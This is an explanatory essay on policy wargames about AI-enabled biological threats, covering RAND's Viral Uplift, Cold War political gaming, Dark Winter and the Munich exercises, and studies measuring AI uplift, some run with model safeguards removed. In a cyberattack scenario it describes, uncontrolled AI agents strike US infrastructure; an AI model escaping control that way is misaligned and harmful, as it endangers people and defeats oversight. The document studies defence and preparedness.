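# Wargaming government responses to AI-enabled biological threats

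## What a policy wargame is, and the threat it is asked about

A policy wargame is a structured exercise in which people make decisions in assigned roles during a fictional crisis. In one recent version, about a dozen people sit around a table for two hours, each in a cabinet role representing, for example, the State Department, the Treasury, or the intelligence agencies. An expert briefs them on a pandemic caused by a virus that an AI system helped create. The discussion leader, playing the National Security Advisor, asks what they want to tell the President. They question the expert, disagree, and settle on a recommendation. The expert then returns with later and usually worse news, and the group decides again.

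RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, ran this exercise, called Viral Uplift, ten times with 119 participants in total. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Infinite Potential*. Viral Uplift is one of a family of "Day After" exercises about advanced AI, which share a format of ten to 16 players, two rounds of play and no preparation. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) described that format in a sister report on a cyberattack scenario, also titled *Infinite Potential*. All of these are tabletop exercises, which are wargames played as a guided discussion, without moving real people or equipment.

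### Neighbouring methods

A computer simulation of an epidemic runs on equations, so once someone has set the infection rate and travel patterns, nobody has to make any more decisions. Wargames often borrow from simulations. In February 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation, and the Munich Security Conference held an exercise about a fictional pandemic with 60 million deaths, using an epidemiological model built by two analysts at the consultancy Deloitte. But *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) draws its findings from what the 14 participants said to each other rather than from the model.

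An operational drill tests whether people can carry out an existing procedure. For example, ambulance crews drive to the hospital, or a laboratory processes dummy samples under time pressure. A tabletop exercise comes earlier, when it is still unclear what the procedure should be or whether anyone has written one.

Unlike a forecast, which gives the probability of an event, a wargame takes the event as given and is used to study what people do next. Girven, who co-wrote Viral Uplift, described the aim of RAND's series as "not prediction but preparedness". A scenario can therefore be useful even if it is improbable, though players presumably won't play it seriously if they find it absurd.

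Of these methods, the red-team study is the easiest to confuse with a wargame because it also has people play roles in a made-up situation, but they play the attacker so that researchers can measure a capability. In RAND's well-known study of chatbots and biological attacks, teams of experts played malicious nonstate actors and planned a hypothetical attack, some with the internet alone and others with the internet and a chatbot (RAND, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, 2024, a newsletter summary). *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two sets of plans.

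Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating that result as conclusive. The study had only 15 groups of three, and he thought its limitations serious enough that it should guide further research more than policy. The chatbots it tested are also long out of date, but its design is still relevant here. The red-team study had a comparison group and measured an outcome, the viability of a plan, while RAND's cabinet exercises have no comparison group or measured outcome. Instead, notetakers record the players' discussion, and analysts read the notes for the judgments that shaped it and the capabilities and plans the players wished they had. The red-team method is used to study what an attacker can do with AI, and the cabinet exercises are used to study what a government would do afterwards.

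### Why the crisis lands at the National Security Council

The US President uses the National Security Council to coordinate foreign, military and intelligence policy across departments. Congress created the council in 1947, and the President chairs it. Its Principals Committee brings together cabinet-level officials without the President. The National Security Advisor, the President's senior aide on these matters, convenes the committee, which usually produces a recommendation for the President.

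An ordinary outbreak is mainly a matter for health officials. Once somebody suspects that a person made the pathogen, other departments have to get involved, and they meet in the Principals Committee. Intelligence agencies have to work out who caused the outbreak and whether it was deliberate, accidental or natural, which is called attribution. Diplomats have to deal with governments that may be victims, suspects or both. The military has to say what it could do to a culprit. If an AI model was involved, somebody also has to decide what happens to the model and the company that built it, which is not clearly any one department's job.

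The real committee might not be well prepared. At a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory workshop in March 2026, participants from policy, military, academic and technical backgrounds discussed how the US government had stood down several biosecurity institutions, including the central White House coordinating function. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that many experts saw the country as more vulnerable to biological threats than ever. An exercise that gives each player a briefing and a set of staff-prepared options may therefore include staff work that the committee would lack in a real crisis.

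### What counts as an AI-enabled biological threat

An AI-enabled biological threat is any biological danger that someone creates or worsens with the help of AI. That help can come from two kinds of software. Chatbots, which are built on large language models, can explain a method, help with a plan, and suggest why something went wrong. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data that predict or design molecules or genetic sequences. Severance and colleagues use the standard example of a tool for designing new proteins, which has mostly medical uses. They expect such tools to handle more complex biological systems and to merge with chatbots, which would let people use them without the training they now require.

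Roughly, a chatbot increases the number of people who could do what experts already know how to do, while a design tool might extend what experts can do. The two also call for different controls. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can monitor it for dangerous requests and refuse them. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that anyone can download an open model, alter it and run it without a company monitoring its use.

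The release of a virus may be accidental or deliberate. In RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, the virus escapes by accident, and states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons. In the Munich scenario, an extremist group engineers the virus and releases it on purpose. The difference matters to the officials in the game because an accident leaves no attacker to deter or punish, but they may not know for some time which kind of release they are facing.

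The Livermore participants had little doubt that Russia, China, North Korea and Iran could build biological weapons if they chose to, but found their intentions much harder to judge. They thought most terrorist groups have little use for a weapon that works slowly and is hard to trace to them, because terrorism depends on visible attacks with a known author. Apocalyptic groups are the exception, but they are few and, in the participants' view, too small to have the resources. The attackers in the Munich scenario are both apocalyptic and well resourced, with trained virologists among their members, a combination that would be rare by this reasoning. Severance and colleagues nonetheless report as their first finding that the scenario is plausible. Both groups were well qualified, and they may have meant different things by "plausible", since a rare combination is still possible.

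### The evidence on uplift in late 2026

How seriously to take any such scenario depends partly on uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to a person's ability to cause harm beyond what they could do with other resources alone. For example, a chatbot that recites a textbook provides no uplift to someone who already owns the textbook.

One way to measure how much AI helps would-be attackers is to have people write plans. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), one group had basic internet resources and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. In a July 2026 summary of trials of this type, the Bipartisan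 Commission wrote that people with modest scientific backgrounds produce significantly stronger plans when they have a frontier model. That conflicts with RAND's null result of 2024. Better models are the simplest explanation, though the trials also differed in who took part and how long they had. Trials of this type test only what people can write, not whether they could carry out the plan.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had minimal laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading chatbots of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making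 a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Both groups received training only in safety and the basics of using a chatbot.

Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This is only weak evidence that chatbots do not help. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of about 19% and 40%, and they calculate that with so few successes they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks after the fact, their best estimate was that a chatbot made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a doubling, but they are evidence against an enormous effect. The chatbot group also tended to get further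 through the steps of each task, even where it did not finish more often.

Some details of the trial explain why a model can score well on tests without making its users more skilled in practice. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences, and a novice would struggle to notice. Participants who used the chatbots more did no better on the one task with enough successes to check. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Hong and colleagues add that participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project, and that the result does not estimate the worst case for frontier models. The models date from mid-2025, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

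The developers' own classifications point towards more concern. Since July 2025, OpenAI has treated its leading systems as "High" in biology, a precautionary label for models that could give a novice meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic uses two thresholds. CB-1 covers models that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers models that could replace the very specialised expertise needed to make novel ones. In its system card for *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the safety document published with that model in June, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not reach CB-2. It called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

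By September Anthropic was releasing its newest model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but found the judgment hard to verify, because it relied heavily on the opinions of a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of it.

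These classifications and the Hong trial conflict less than they seem. A developer that treats a model as CB-1 is deciding how much to protect it while its risk is uncertain. Hong and colleagues measured what one group of novices accomplished with older models. Neither establishes how much a determined person would gain from a current model with its safeguards removed.

An argument about tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people learn at the bench and find hard to put into words, underlies much of this. If making a pathogen depends on such skill, a chatbot's written instructions can help only so much. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, another RAND publication, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that this assumption gives a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive,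 and they report dialogues in which three chatbots from 2024 gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus. The Livermore participants leaned toward the opposite view, that new technology can help but does not replace the many separate skills involved, which include storing, transporting and delivering an agent as well as growing it.

The Hong trial offers some support to both sides. Hardly anyone finished the core sequence, which supports the view that tacit knowledge is a barrier. But participants did far better at growing cells than the researchers had predicted. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of participants managed it with the internet alone, and 69% with chatbots. It seems that a patient beginner can learn at least some of what is called tacit knowledge from a video.

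Kaelber (2026), who researches AI-accelerated bioengineering, takes a middle position in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. He thinks that AI tools already let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses, but that the tools cannot invent a virus from nothing or remove the need for laboratory supplies. He also mentions five incidents, made public by Anthropic in September 2026, in which people who hid what country they were in tried to get Claude to help them make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. These incidents are evidence that people are seeking such help, but not that the help would have worked. In August, Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reported RAND's latest view that the risk is potentially catastrophic but manageable.

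For an exercise designer, this is enough to make the premise reasonable and too little to say how likely it is.

### No past case to learn from

Researchers who want to know how a government behaves in a crisis usually start with the last one, but there is no past AI-enabled biological attack to study. Biological attacks are rare in general. The Livermore participants named the 2001 anthrax letters and the Rajneeshee sect's 1984 attack in Oregon, and found no good explanation for why there have been so few. Neither attack set off a pandemic. COVID-19 left an enormous record of how governments handle a pandemic, but no cabinet had to decide what to do about an AI model that had helped make a virus, or about rivals racing to do the same.

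Researchers also cannot study the government's response by experiment. Hong and colleagues could give novices a harmless virus and count how many succeeded, but no one can release a dangerous virus to see what the Principals Committee recommends. Researchers can interview officials about what they would do, but the officials would be guessing about a meeting they have never attended.

Smith and colleagues use games because, they argue, games are useful when researchers do not yet know which factors in a problem matter or how they affect one another. The players' questions and disagreements begin to show this. They also expect that, because the effects of very advanced AI are so uncertain, the US government is more likely to make policy in response to particular crises than to rely mainly on policy made in advance. If they are right, much of that policy will come out of meetings like the one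 RAND imitates, held in a hurry by people who have never faced the problem before.

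## From Cold War crisis games to simulated bioterrorism

Most parts of a Viral Uplift session are decades older than the AI models in its scenario. RAND began playing out political crises in the 1950s. Its researchers wanted to know what governments would do in a confrontation between nuclear powers, but there were almost no historical examples, a difficulty much like today's. Later designers kept some parts of RAND's game and dropped others, and the omissions limit what anyone can learn from the modern version.

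### Why RAND stopped keeping score

Traditional war games end with a winner. In the 19th century, elaborate rule books determined the outcome of each clash, and counting territory and casualties at the end showed who had won. When RAND's researchers first tried to design a game of international politics, they kept some of that arithmetic, assigning numerical values to political and economic factors and trying to calculate which strategies did better.

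RAND soon gave up on formal rules and payoffs. Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran similar games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), explained in a lecture, *Political Gaming* (1959), that RAND had concluded they would oversimplify the world and confuse any assessment of the strategies. If a player threatens to leave an alliance, for example, the designer can score that move only by having already decided what the alliance is worth and how much its members fear losing it, which is most of what the players are there to argue about.

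This left a structured argument in which experts played governments and wrote down their moves. A team of umpires ruled on whether each move was plausible before it took effect. Another team, called "nature", introduced events that no player had chosen, such as a new crisis elsewhere in the world when play slowed. In RAND's AI exercises, the briefing expert fills nature's role by returning with bad news. No one has quite the umpires' role of ruling that a move would fail, so a recommendation can sound good without anyone testing it.

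In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, the RAND researchers Goldhamer and Speier (1959) valued the political game as a way to teach, to test a strategy before using it, and to find problems that need more research. They did not think they had settled the game's form, and they listed variants that a thorough study of the method should try.

Harold Guetzkow at Northwestern University, by contrast, kept his games quantitative. His players ran invented countries with fixed units of resources and made stylised moves to gain as much as they could. Because the countries were invented, players could not just act out their ideas of how the Soviet Union, for example, was supposed to react, and Guetzkow could use the results to test theories of international politics. Bloomfield thought this gave up too much realism for anyone who wanted to train officials or plan policy. But games without a score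 are hard to compare with one another, and Viral Uplift has the same problem because its analysts work from notes of a conversation.

### What the crisis games were for

In autumn 1958, MIT invited senior scholars and officials to Endicott House for a three-day game about a coup against the Polish government. Some of the ten teams represented groups of countries in Africa, Asia or Latin America, because the organisers expected the crisis to reach the United Nations. RAND had shared its experience with MIT, and *Three Experiments in Political Gaming* (1959) mentions that Paul Kecskemeti, a RAND specialist on Central and Eastern Europe, was at the game.

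Much of Bloomfield's advice to designers would be familiar to players of recent exercises. He preferred to hide the problem from players until the game began, then open with invented press releases about a growing crisis. An hour of play could represent a week or a month, with an umpire explaining what had happened in between. In another MIT game, the staff wrote a world newspaper each night, and the players read in the morning about overnight events that upset their plans.

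Bloomfield also wanted each team to write down its goals and expectations for the crisis before its first move, so that everyone could later compare them with what had happened. He reported that practically all participants agreed this post-mortem was perhaps the most valuable part of the exercise. He warned against relying on a session held immediately afterwards, since players needed time to come out of their roles. RAND's two-hour AI exercises include the review in the same session as the game.

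In September 1961, the economist Thomas Schelling ran crisis games at Camp David for officials from across the national security agencies who were handling the real standoff over Berlin. His best-known argument for the method is that nobody, however careful or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent with different aims may well do one of those things. Bloomfield had made a similar case two years earlier, when he praised the game's "exposure to the antagonistic will of another", which he thought neither solitary thinking nor cooperative discussion could supply.

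A crisis in Poland could in principle end a game within five minutes if one side saw no alternative to using its strategic forces. But Bloomfield concluded from the Endicott House game that such a crisis need not lead to war as long as the teams tried to act as their governments probably would. However, scholars and officials at a conference centre might be calmer than the governments they were playing.

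Bloomfield was much more confident that games could teach than that they could predict, though he reported some striking anticipations of real events. Players in a 1956 RAND game dealt with serious divisions in NATO over using force against Nasser's Egypt, and newspapers soon reported such divisions. In 1958, some MIT students foresaw a revolt by French settlers and soldiers in Algeria, a move whose plausibility the umpires had questioned. But these are a few correct guesses out of an unknown number, and Bloomfield drew no firm conclusion from them.

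He thought a game had "little or no educational value" for experienced practitioners, though it might still help them plan policy. His view casts some doubt on the claim, now made for wargames, that they prepare officials for real crises. But he was thinking of practitioners playing out the kind of problem they already worked on, and a Treasury official who has to advise on an engineered virus is presumably closer to one of his trainees.

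Bloomfield also passed on a suggestion for finding out what the game itself contributes. Several groups would play the same problem while other people discussed it using ordinary planning methods and "one mad genius in a closet" tried to anticipate everything alone. RAND's repeated runs of its AI scenarios approximate the several groups, though in the cyberattack series Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs. RAND's work still lacks the comparisons with ordinary planning and with one person working alone.

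### A crisis in steps, then back to the present

A three-day game with ten teams is hard to repeat, especially with senior people. In the early 1990s Roger Molander and colleagues at RAND developed a shorter exercise called "The Day After", first to study the spread of nuclear weapons and later attacks on computer networks. The players formed a single side and advised their own government. They worked through a future crisis in steps, each with new and usually worse facts. Then they returned to the present and discussed what the government should do now to prepare for a similar crisis.

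The return to the present makes the method attractive to a policy institute because players finish a Day After exercise with a list of actions to take now, whereas a Cold War game might leave them with a better sense of the situation in Berlin. The list is probably biased, though, because people who have just spent an hour wishing they had a particular capability will want to buy it, and the exercise has not shown them the other crises that the same money could help with.

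Having only one side is a real weakness by the standards of Schelling and Bloomfield. If nobody plays the opponent, surprises can come only from the scenario and from colleagues on the same committee. Players still face disagreement between departments, which matters a great deal when the question is how a government will respond.

Smith and colleagues say that the Day After method inspired RAND's AI exercises, and their cyberattack scenario shows how its steps work. In the first turn, an unknown attacker has struck robots, vehicles and infrastructure across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. The players have to recommend a response without knowing who was responsible. They thought the attack would be an act of war requiring a strong military response if China was behind it, but they wanted rapid cooperation with China to stop the spread if it came from a rogue AI. It would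 be very hard to do both. In the second turn, set about a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, and they have to deal with the consequences of their earlier advice. Giving players all the facts in a single briefing would have hidden how much their recommendations depended on attribution.

RAND sets these crises 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume the world is otherwise much as it is today. At the end of the second turn, the facilitator asks players to reconsider their first responses. Only some versions return fully to the present, where players discuss what could have prevented or softened the crisis.

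### From nuclear weapons to viruses

Tabletop exercises about engineered viruses predate the AI era. In March 1998, about 40 officials from a range of federal agencies took part in a White House exercise on bioterrorism, which the *New York Times* described the following month. In the scenario, terrorists had spread a virus along the border with Mexico. The players at first took it for smallpox, against which a vaccine exists. They learned in a later briefing that it was an engineered hybrid of smallpox and the Marburg virus, and they had no vaccine or cure for Marburg.

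Two years later, US officials ran a much larger exercise, TOPOFF 2000 (short for "top officials"), in several locations. Its biological part, an operational drill rather than a tabletop exercise, took place in Denver from 20 to 23 May. *Lessons learned from a full-scale bioterrorism exercise* (Hoffman and Norton, 2000) describes how local, state and federal officials and the staff of three hospitals responded to a simulated plague attack. In the scenario, they learned that somebody had secretly released the bacterium as an aerosol at the city's performing arts centre three days earlier.

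The Denver exercise was less of a surprise than its scenario implied. The organisers had suggested the likely weekend and the possible agents, so Colorado began preparing about eight weeks ahead. The state made temporary appointments to the governor's 19-person expert committee on epidemics and recruited 25 epidemiologists and emergency managers. Any success in Denver is therefore evidence of how a city performs with advance warning.

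Even so, *Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks*, a review of hospital preparedness, describes the simulated hospitals as short of antibiotics and ventilators by the third day after the release, when there were nearly 800 cases and more than 100 deaths. By the end of the exercise, a week after the attack, the estimates had reached 3,700 cases and 2,000 deaths, including cases in other cities and abroad. Hospitals that had at first seen two or three times their usual number of patients were seeing up to ten times the usual number, and could not isolate the infectious ones well enough to protect their staff.

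TOPOFF showed how the shortage affected hospitals. It showed less about how officials in Washington would debate who should get the scarce medicine. Studying that debate required simulating a National Security Council meeting.

### Dark Winter, June 2001

Two years before she helped design Dark Winter, O'Toole wrote a story about a smallpox attack to start a discussion about how institutions would cope. In *Smallpox* (O'Toole, 1999), the vice-president speaks to 1,000 people at a university in an invented city called Northeast, and an epidemic follows. Dark Winter asked participants to respond to a similar attack.

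John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had the idea for the exercise. O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University designed it with Randy Larsen and Mark DeMier of ANSER, a nonprofit research institute. An organisation in Oklahoma City paid for the exercise, which took place at Andrews Air Force Base outside Washington on 22 and 23 June 2001.

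The players were well known in their fields, and several had held the jobs they played or similar ones. According to the organisers' page, Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the former senator Sam Nunn played the President, and David Gergen, who had advised several real presidents, played the National Security Advisor. James Woolsey and William Sessions played their old roles as heads of the CIA and the FBI. Margaret Hamburg was health secretary, Frank Wisner secretary of state, John White defence secretary and George Terwilliger attorney general. Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Working journalists played the press and questioned the President at length. The page gives the number of participants as 14 and the organisers' paper gives it as 12, perhaps because they separate players from supporting roles differently.

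In *Unprepared*, the sociologist Lakoff traces Dark Winter back to RAND's political games. RAND's players in the 1960s faced a red team, a group that played the enemy, but Lakoff points out that Dark Winter had none. The disease was the only opponent, and the players' task was to discover their own country's weaknesses. He also writes that the organisers chose well-known players partly because other officials would believe what they said afterwards.

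The controllers, acting as deputies and special assistants, opened each meeting with briefings and then offered policy options. They also gave individual players memos about matters in their own departments. News summaries and five video clips provided the public's view. The script, Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), omits the text of the video clips and everything the players said or decided, but it includes the briefings and memos, which show where some of the later arguments began.

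It is 9 December 2002. The National Security Council has met to discuss Iraqi troops near Kuwait, but the President has just learned of smallpox in Oklahoma City. There are 20 confirmed cases and 30 more suspected in Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania. Nobody knows the source. According to a memo, the council should focus on who should get the vaccine, whether to keep sending troops to the region, and what to tell the allies and the American people.

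The players also had to respond to the Iraq crisis, and another memo set out three ways to deter an invasion. The fastest would take five days but could do little against the forces already near the border. The strongest would take 14 days and would leave the United States less able to respond anywhere else. Troops also needed vaccine, and the players had only 12 million doses for the whole country. The council set aside a share for the Defense Department, which it thought would need about a million doses. Instead of vaccinating the whole population, it used the rest for medical and public safety staff and for the contacts of each patient, an approach called ring vaccination. It also decided to tell the public everything.

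*In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (CIDRAP News, 2002) recounts the game, drawing on the organisers' paper. By 15 December in the scenario, there are 2,000 cases in 15 states and 300 people are dead. Only 1.25 million doses of vaccine remain, and vaccination has turned violent in some places. The council orders a crash programme to make more vaccine and accepts an offer of doses from Russia. At a press conference, the President asks people to work together and follow medical advice.

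By 22 December, there are 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and the vaccine has run out, with no more due for at least four weeks. Health experts still expect to contain the epidemic, but their worst case is 3 million cases and a million deaths. The game ends when three newspapers receive anonymous letters demanding that US forces leave Saudi Arabia and the Persian Gulf.

The players got stuck early because nobody could tell them where the attacks had happened or how large the epidemic would become. Some wanted to seal off whole areas but did not at first understand what that would involve. Nunn later told Congress that with the vaccine running out, the only other strategy was isolation, "but you don't know who to isolate".

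They also disagreed about who was in charge. Some states had begun to close their borders, and a council member wanted the President to take control of the National Guard, the part-time force that governors normally command. When a governor objected, the attorney general replied that "this question got settled at Appomattox", where the main Confederate army surrendered in 1865. Keating warned that the governors would not let Washington turn their states into "leper colonies", according to CIDRAP News.

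O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002), in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*, drew their lessons from what players said and decided during the exercise, and from the players' congressional testimony and interviews in the following months. They concluded that leaders knew little about bioterrorism or their options, and would depend on medical and public health experts throughout the response. Lack of vaccine would severely limit what leaders could do, and hospitals could not absorb the surge of patients. Federal and state authorities might clash over their powers, and no government could end an epidemic without the public's trust.

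Lakoff says the designers built the exercise to draw attention to problems that specialists had already identified, including the vaccine shortage and the lack of plans to coordinate federal and state officials. He argues that no decision could have averted disaster, because the attack was so large and the vaccine so scarce. O'Toole and colleagues describe a more responsive game, in which they worked the players' decisions into the story as far as possible and key decisions affected the outcome. Both accounts could be right, because the council could change who got the vaccine first, and perhaps how angry the governors became, but not how much vaccine there was.

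The vaccine shortage was therefore a premise of Dark Winter rather than a finding. The quarrel between Washington and the states is harder to classify. The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense had scripted opening remarks for the governor, who said he would like to promise all 3.5 million Oklahomans a vaccination within 72 hours. The health department had just released only 100,000 doses, which set up a conflict over vaccine. But the governor also accused the President of creating leper colonies, which the script for that meeting did not tell him to do.

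The most reliable lesson seems to be that the players were unfamiliar with the subject, because the organisers could not have written that into the scenario. Even experienced people did not know what a quarantine would involve. The later testimony is weaker evidence, because by then the players were trying to persuade Congress. Nunn told a Senate committee that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency", almost exactly what he had told a House committee in July.

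### From one cabinet to many governments

Dark Winter had one president, who could give orders to his cabinet. Its organisers next wanted to know what would happen among leaders who had no authority over one another. Atlantic Storm, held in Washington on 14 January 2005, simulated a summit of presidents, prime ministers and other leaders from both sides of the Atlantic during a series of bioterrorist attacks. Inglesby, Brimmer and colleagues report that current or former senior officials played all the leaders. According to the Center for Health Security, each player came from the country or organisation they represented, which avoided the Cold War problem of Americans playing foreigners. People from governments and business watched the discussion.

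Leaders at the summit had to decide whether to give smallpox vaccine to an ally while their own citizens might still need it. In Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack*, Bradley Smith, one of the organisers, said that the world had about 700 million doses, enough for roughly a tenth of its people. The United States had enough for everyone, Canada for about 20% of its population, and Italy and Sweden for about 10%. A vaccine shortage had also set governors against the President in Dark Winter, but the President could overrule them, whereas no leader at the summit could overrule another. The Center for Health Security later counted both exercises as forerunners of Clade X, its 2018 pandemic exercise.

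The Munich series dealt with international response. On 14 February 2019, the day before that year's Munich Security Conference, NTI's *Tabletop Exercise for Senior Global Leaders on International Response* (2019) brought together former national leaders, UN officials, diplomats, health and humanitarian responders, and security experts. Georgetown University and the Center for Global Development were partners. Nunn, who had played the President in Dark Winter and was now NTI's co-chair, took part.

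The story had four phases, each with its own video. Plague breaks out in Vestia, an invented country with a weak government, and spreads abroad. Existing drugs do not work, and nearly 80% of those infected have died. After two months, Vestia's prime minister suspects an attack and asks the UN to investigate. In the last phase, a German laboratory finds that someone engineered the strain to resist treatment, and investigators link it to terrorists in neighbouring Carta. Guetzkow had used invented countries to keep national stereotypes out of his results. Using them at a diplomatic conference also avoids accusing a real government.

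In the February 2020 exercise, suspicion fell on a state instead. *Preventing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Cameron, Yassif and colleagues, 2020) describes an engineered influenza virus that kills travellers from Aplea, a fictional country with a growing biotechnology industry. An investigation eventually finds that Aplea has been running an illegal bioweapons programme and that the virus escaped from one of its laboratories by accident. More than 50 million people die. NTI wrote the scenario in 2019, before anyone knew of COVID-19, and tried out a version in Washington that December.

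Unlike Dark Winter and Viral Uplift, these exercises had participants speak as experts rather than play members of a cabinet. The organisers asked the Munich participants to discuss candidly where the world's arrangements for such a crisis fell short. This format is useful for identifying missing institutions, but less so for finding out what a particular government would do, because nobody has to make decisions on its behalf.

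Cameron and colleagues also state that NTI wrote the recommendations after the exercise and that the participants do not necessarily endorse them. For example, the participants identified a gap, and NTI proposed filling it with an international team to investigate outbreaks that might be natural, accidental or deliberate. The participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets others repeat what people said but not identify who said it, so outside readers cannot check how widely the participants shared a view.

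Kevin O'Prey, who led the 2020 discussion, later co-wrote the report on the February 2025 Munich exercise. Earlier exercises in the series had simulated a terrorist attack and a laboratory accident. The 2025 scenario was again a deliberate attack, this time by extremists who used AI to help engineer the virus.

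## Writing the scenario

NTI partly settled what the participants in Munich would discuss by making the attackers extremists rather than a government. Other governments can threaten a state with sanctions or war, but they have much less leverage over an apocalyptic group. RAND (2026) draws a similar distinction in announcing a real-world strategy for defence against AI-enabled bioweapons. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with little money or training. A well-funded group or a state programme can often get around such barriers, so it may work better to raise the cost of an attack or the odds of getting caught. The designer's choice of attacker will therefore steer discussion towards screening orders for ingredients if the attacker is a lone amateur, or towards deterrence if it is a state.

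The designer also has to decide what AI contributed, how the disease spreads and kills, what the players learn at each stage, and when the story takes place. These choices are easier to make by working backwards from a research question. For their cyberattack scenario, Smith and colleagues wanted to study both attacks that a state carries out with AI and AI systems that escape human control, so they wrote one attack that either could explain. Nobody knows what form loss of control might take, but they chose to emphasise it because of how much harm it could do rather than how likely it is.

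### Why the story starts next year

RAND's researchers use a 12-to-18-month horizon because AI is developing quickly and they want to know what a crisis could look like soon. Keeping the rest of the world as it is today suits a session without preparation, since players already know most of the setting.

But a crisis set next year leaves players no time to build biosecurity safeguards they don't already have. RAND warns that some will take years to develop, test and put in place.

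It is also a little odd to choose a near date because AI changes quickly and then keep almost everything else the same. The Munich story began 17 months after the exercise, within RAND's range. During those months, OpenAI started treating its leading models as "High" capability in biology, a change that a designer who kept the world as it was in February 2025 would have missed.

### Munich: extremists with design tools

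The Munich scenario begins in Ankovia, an invented country, where cases of an unusual disease appear in several cities at once. The virus spreads through the air. Most infected people have mild symptoms or none, but one in ten become paralysed and cannot breathe without a ventilator. Severance and colleagues divide the scenario into three turns.

| Date in the story | Cases | Deaths | What participants learn |
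|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | The virus has reached 13 countries and shows signs of engineering. No treatment or vaccine works. |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | The World Health Organization declares a pandemic emergency. Investigators identify the attackers and confirm that they used biological design tools. |
| 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 | Distribution of a vaccine begins, and an international commission starts work on the origins of the virus. |

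The attackers, a group called KILL-9, posed as a biotechnology start-up to buy what they needed. This raises the issue of customer checks, because the group looked like an ordinary young company to its suppliers. Its members live on a well-stocked rural compound where they expect to survive the pandemic, which explains why they would release a pathogen that could otherwise kill them too, but also makes them hard to deter.

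Giving the group design tools rather than a chatbot matters just as much. Academic researchers build many such tools and traditionally share them openly, so participants have to discuss whether scientists should restrict access to their own work. A chatbot scenario would have led them to discuss what a company should monitor and refuse. Because KILL-9 has trained virologists, the scenario is about experts using AI to do something worse, and participants can't learn much from it about whether AI lets amateurs do what only experts could do before.

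In the scenario, AI also helps the defenders by speeding up work on a vaccine. Without that detail, players would find it easier to recommend restricting AI tools without considering that the restrictions might also slow vaccine work.

Investigators name the group and its software only four weeks after they suspect an attack. The participants therefore spend little time on attribution, which was central to RAND's cyberattack scenario.

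In the last turn, participants become members of the international commission. The organisers give them six options for preventing misuse of design tools: controls on training data, screening built into the tools, access only for users with a legitimate purpose, penalties, incentives, and voluntary standards such as codes of conduct. For each option, participants must consider how well it would work, whether it is feasible and how much useful science it would hold back, then recommend adopting it, rejecting it or exploring it further.

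The discussion topics for all three turns concern the virus, the tools and ways to prevent a repeat. The commission's job does not include managing the pandemic, such as deciding who should get the last ventilators or whether to close borders. The 60 million deaths give the participants a reason to take rules about software seriously.

### Viral Uplift: an accident and a race

In RAND's Viral Uplift, finding the source of the accidental release would not end the danger, because states and other groups are racing to get weapons like the AI-generated virus that escaped. The players have to deal with the present outbreak and the next weapon at the same time. In Munich, the attackers had planned other attacks, but once the authorities have found their compound, the remaining work is mostly prevention.

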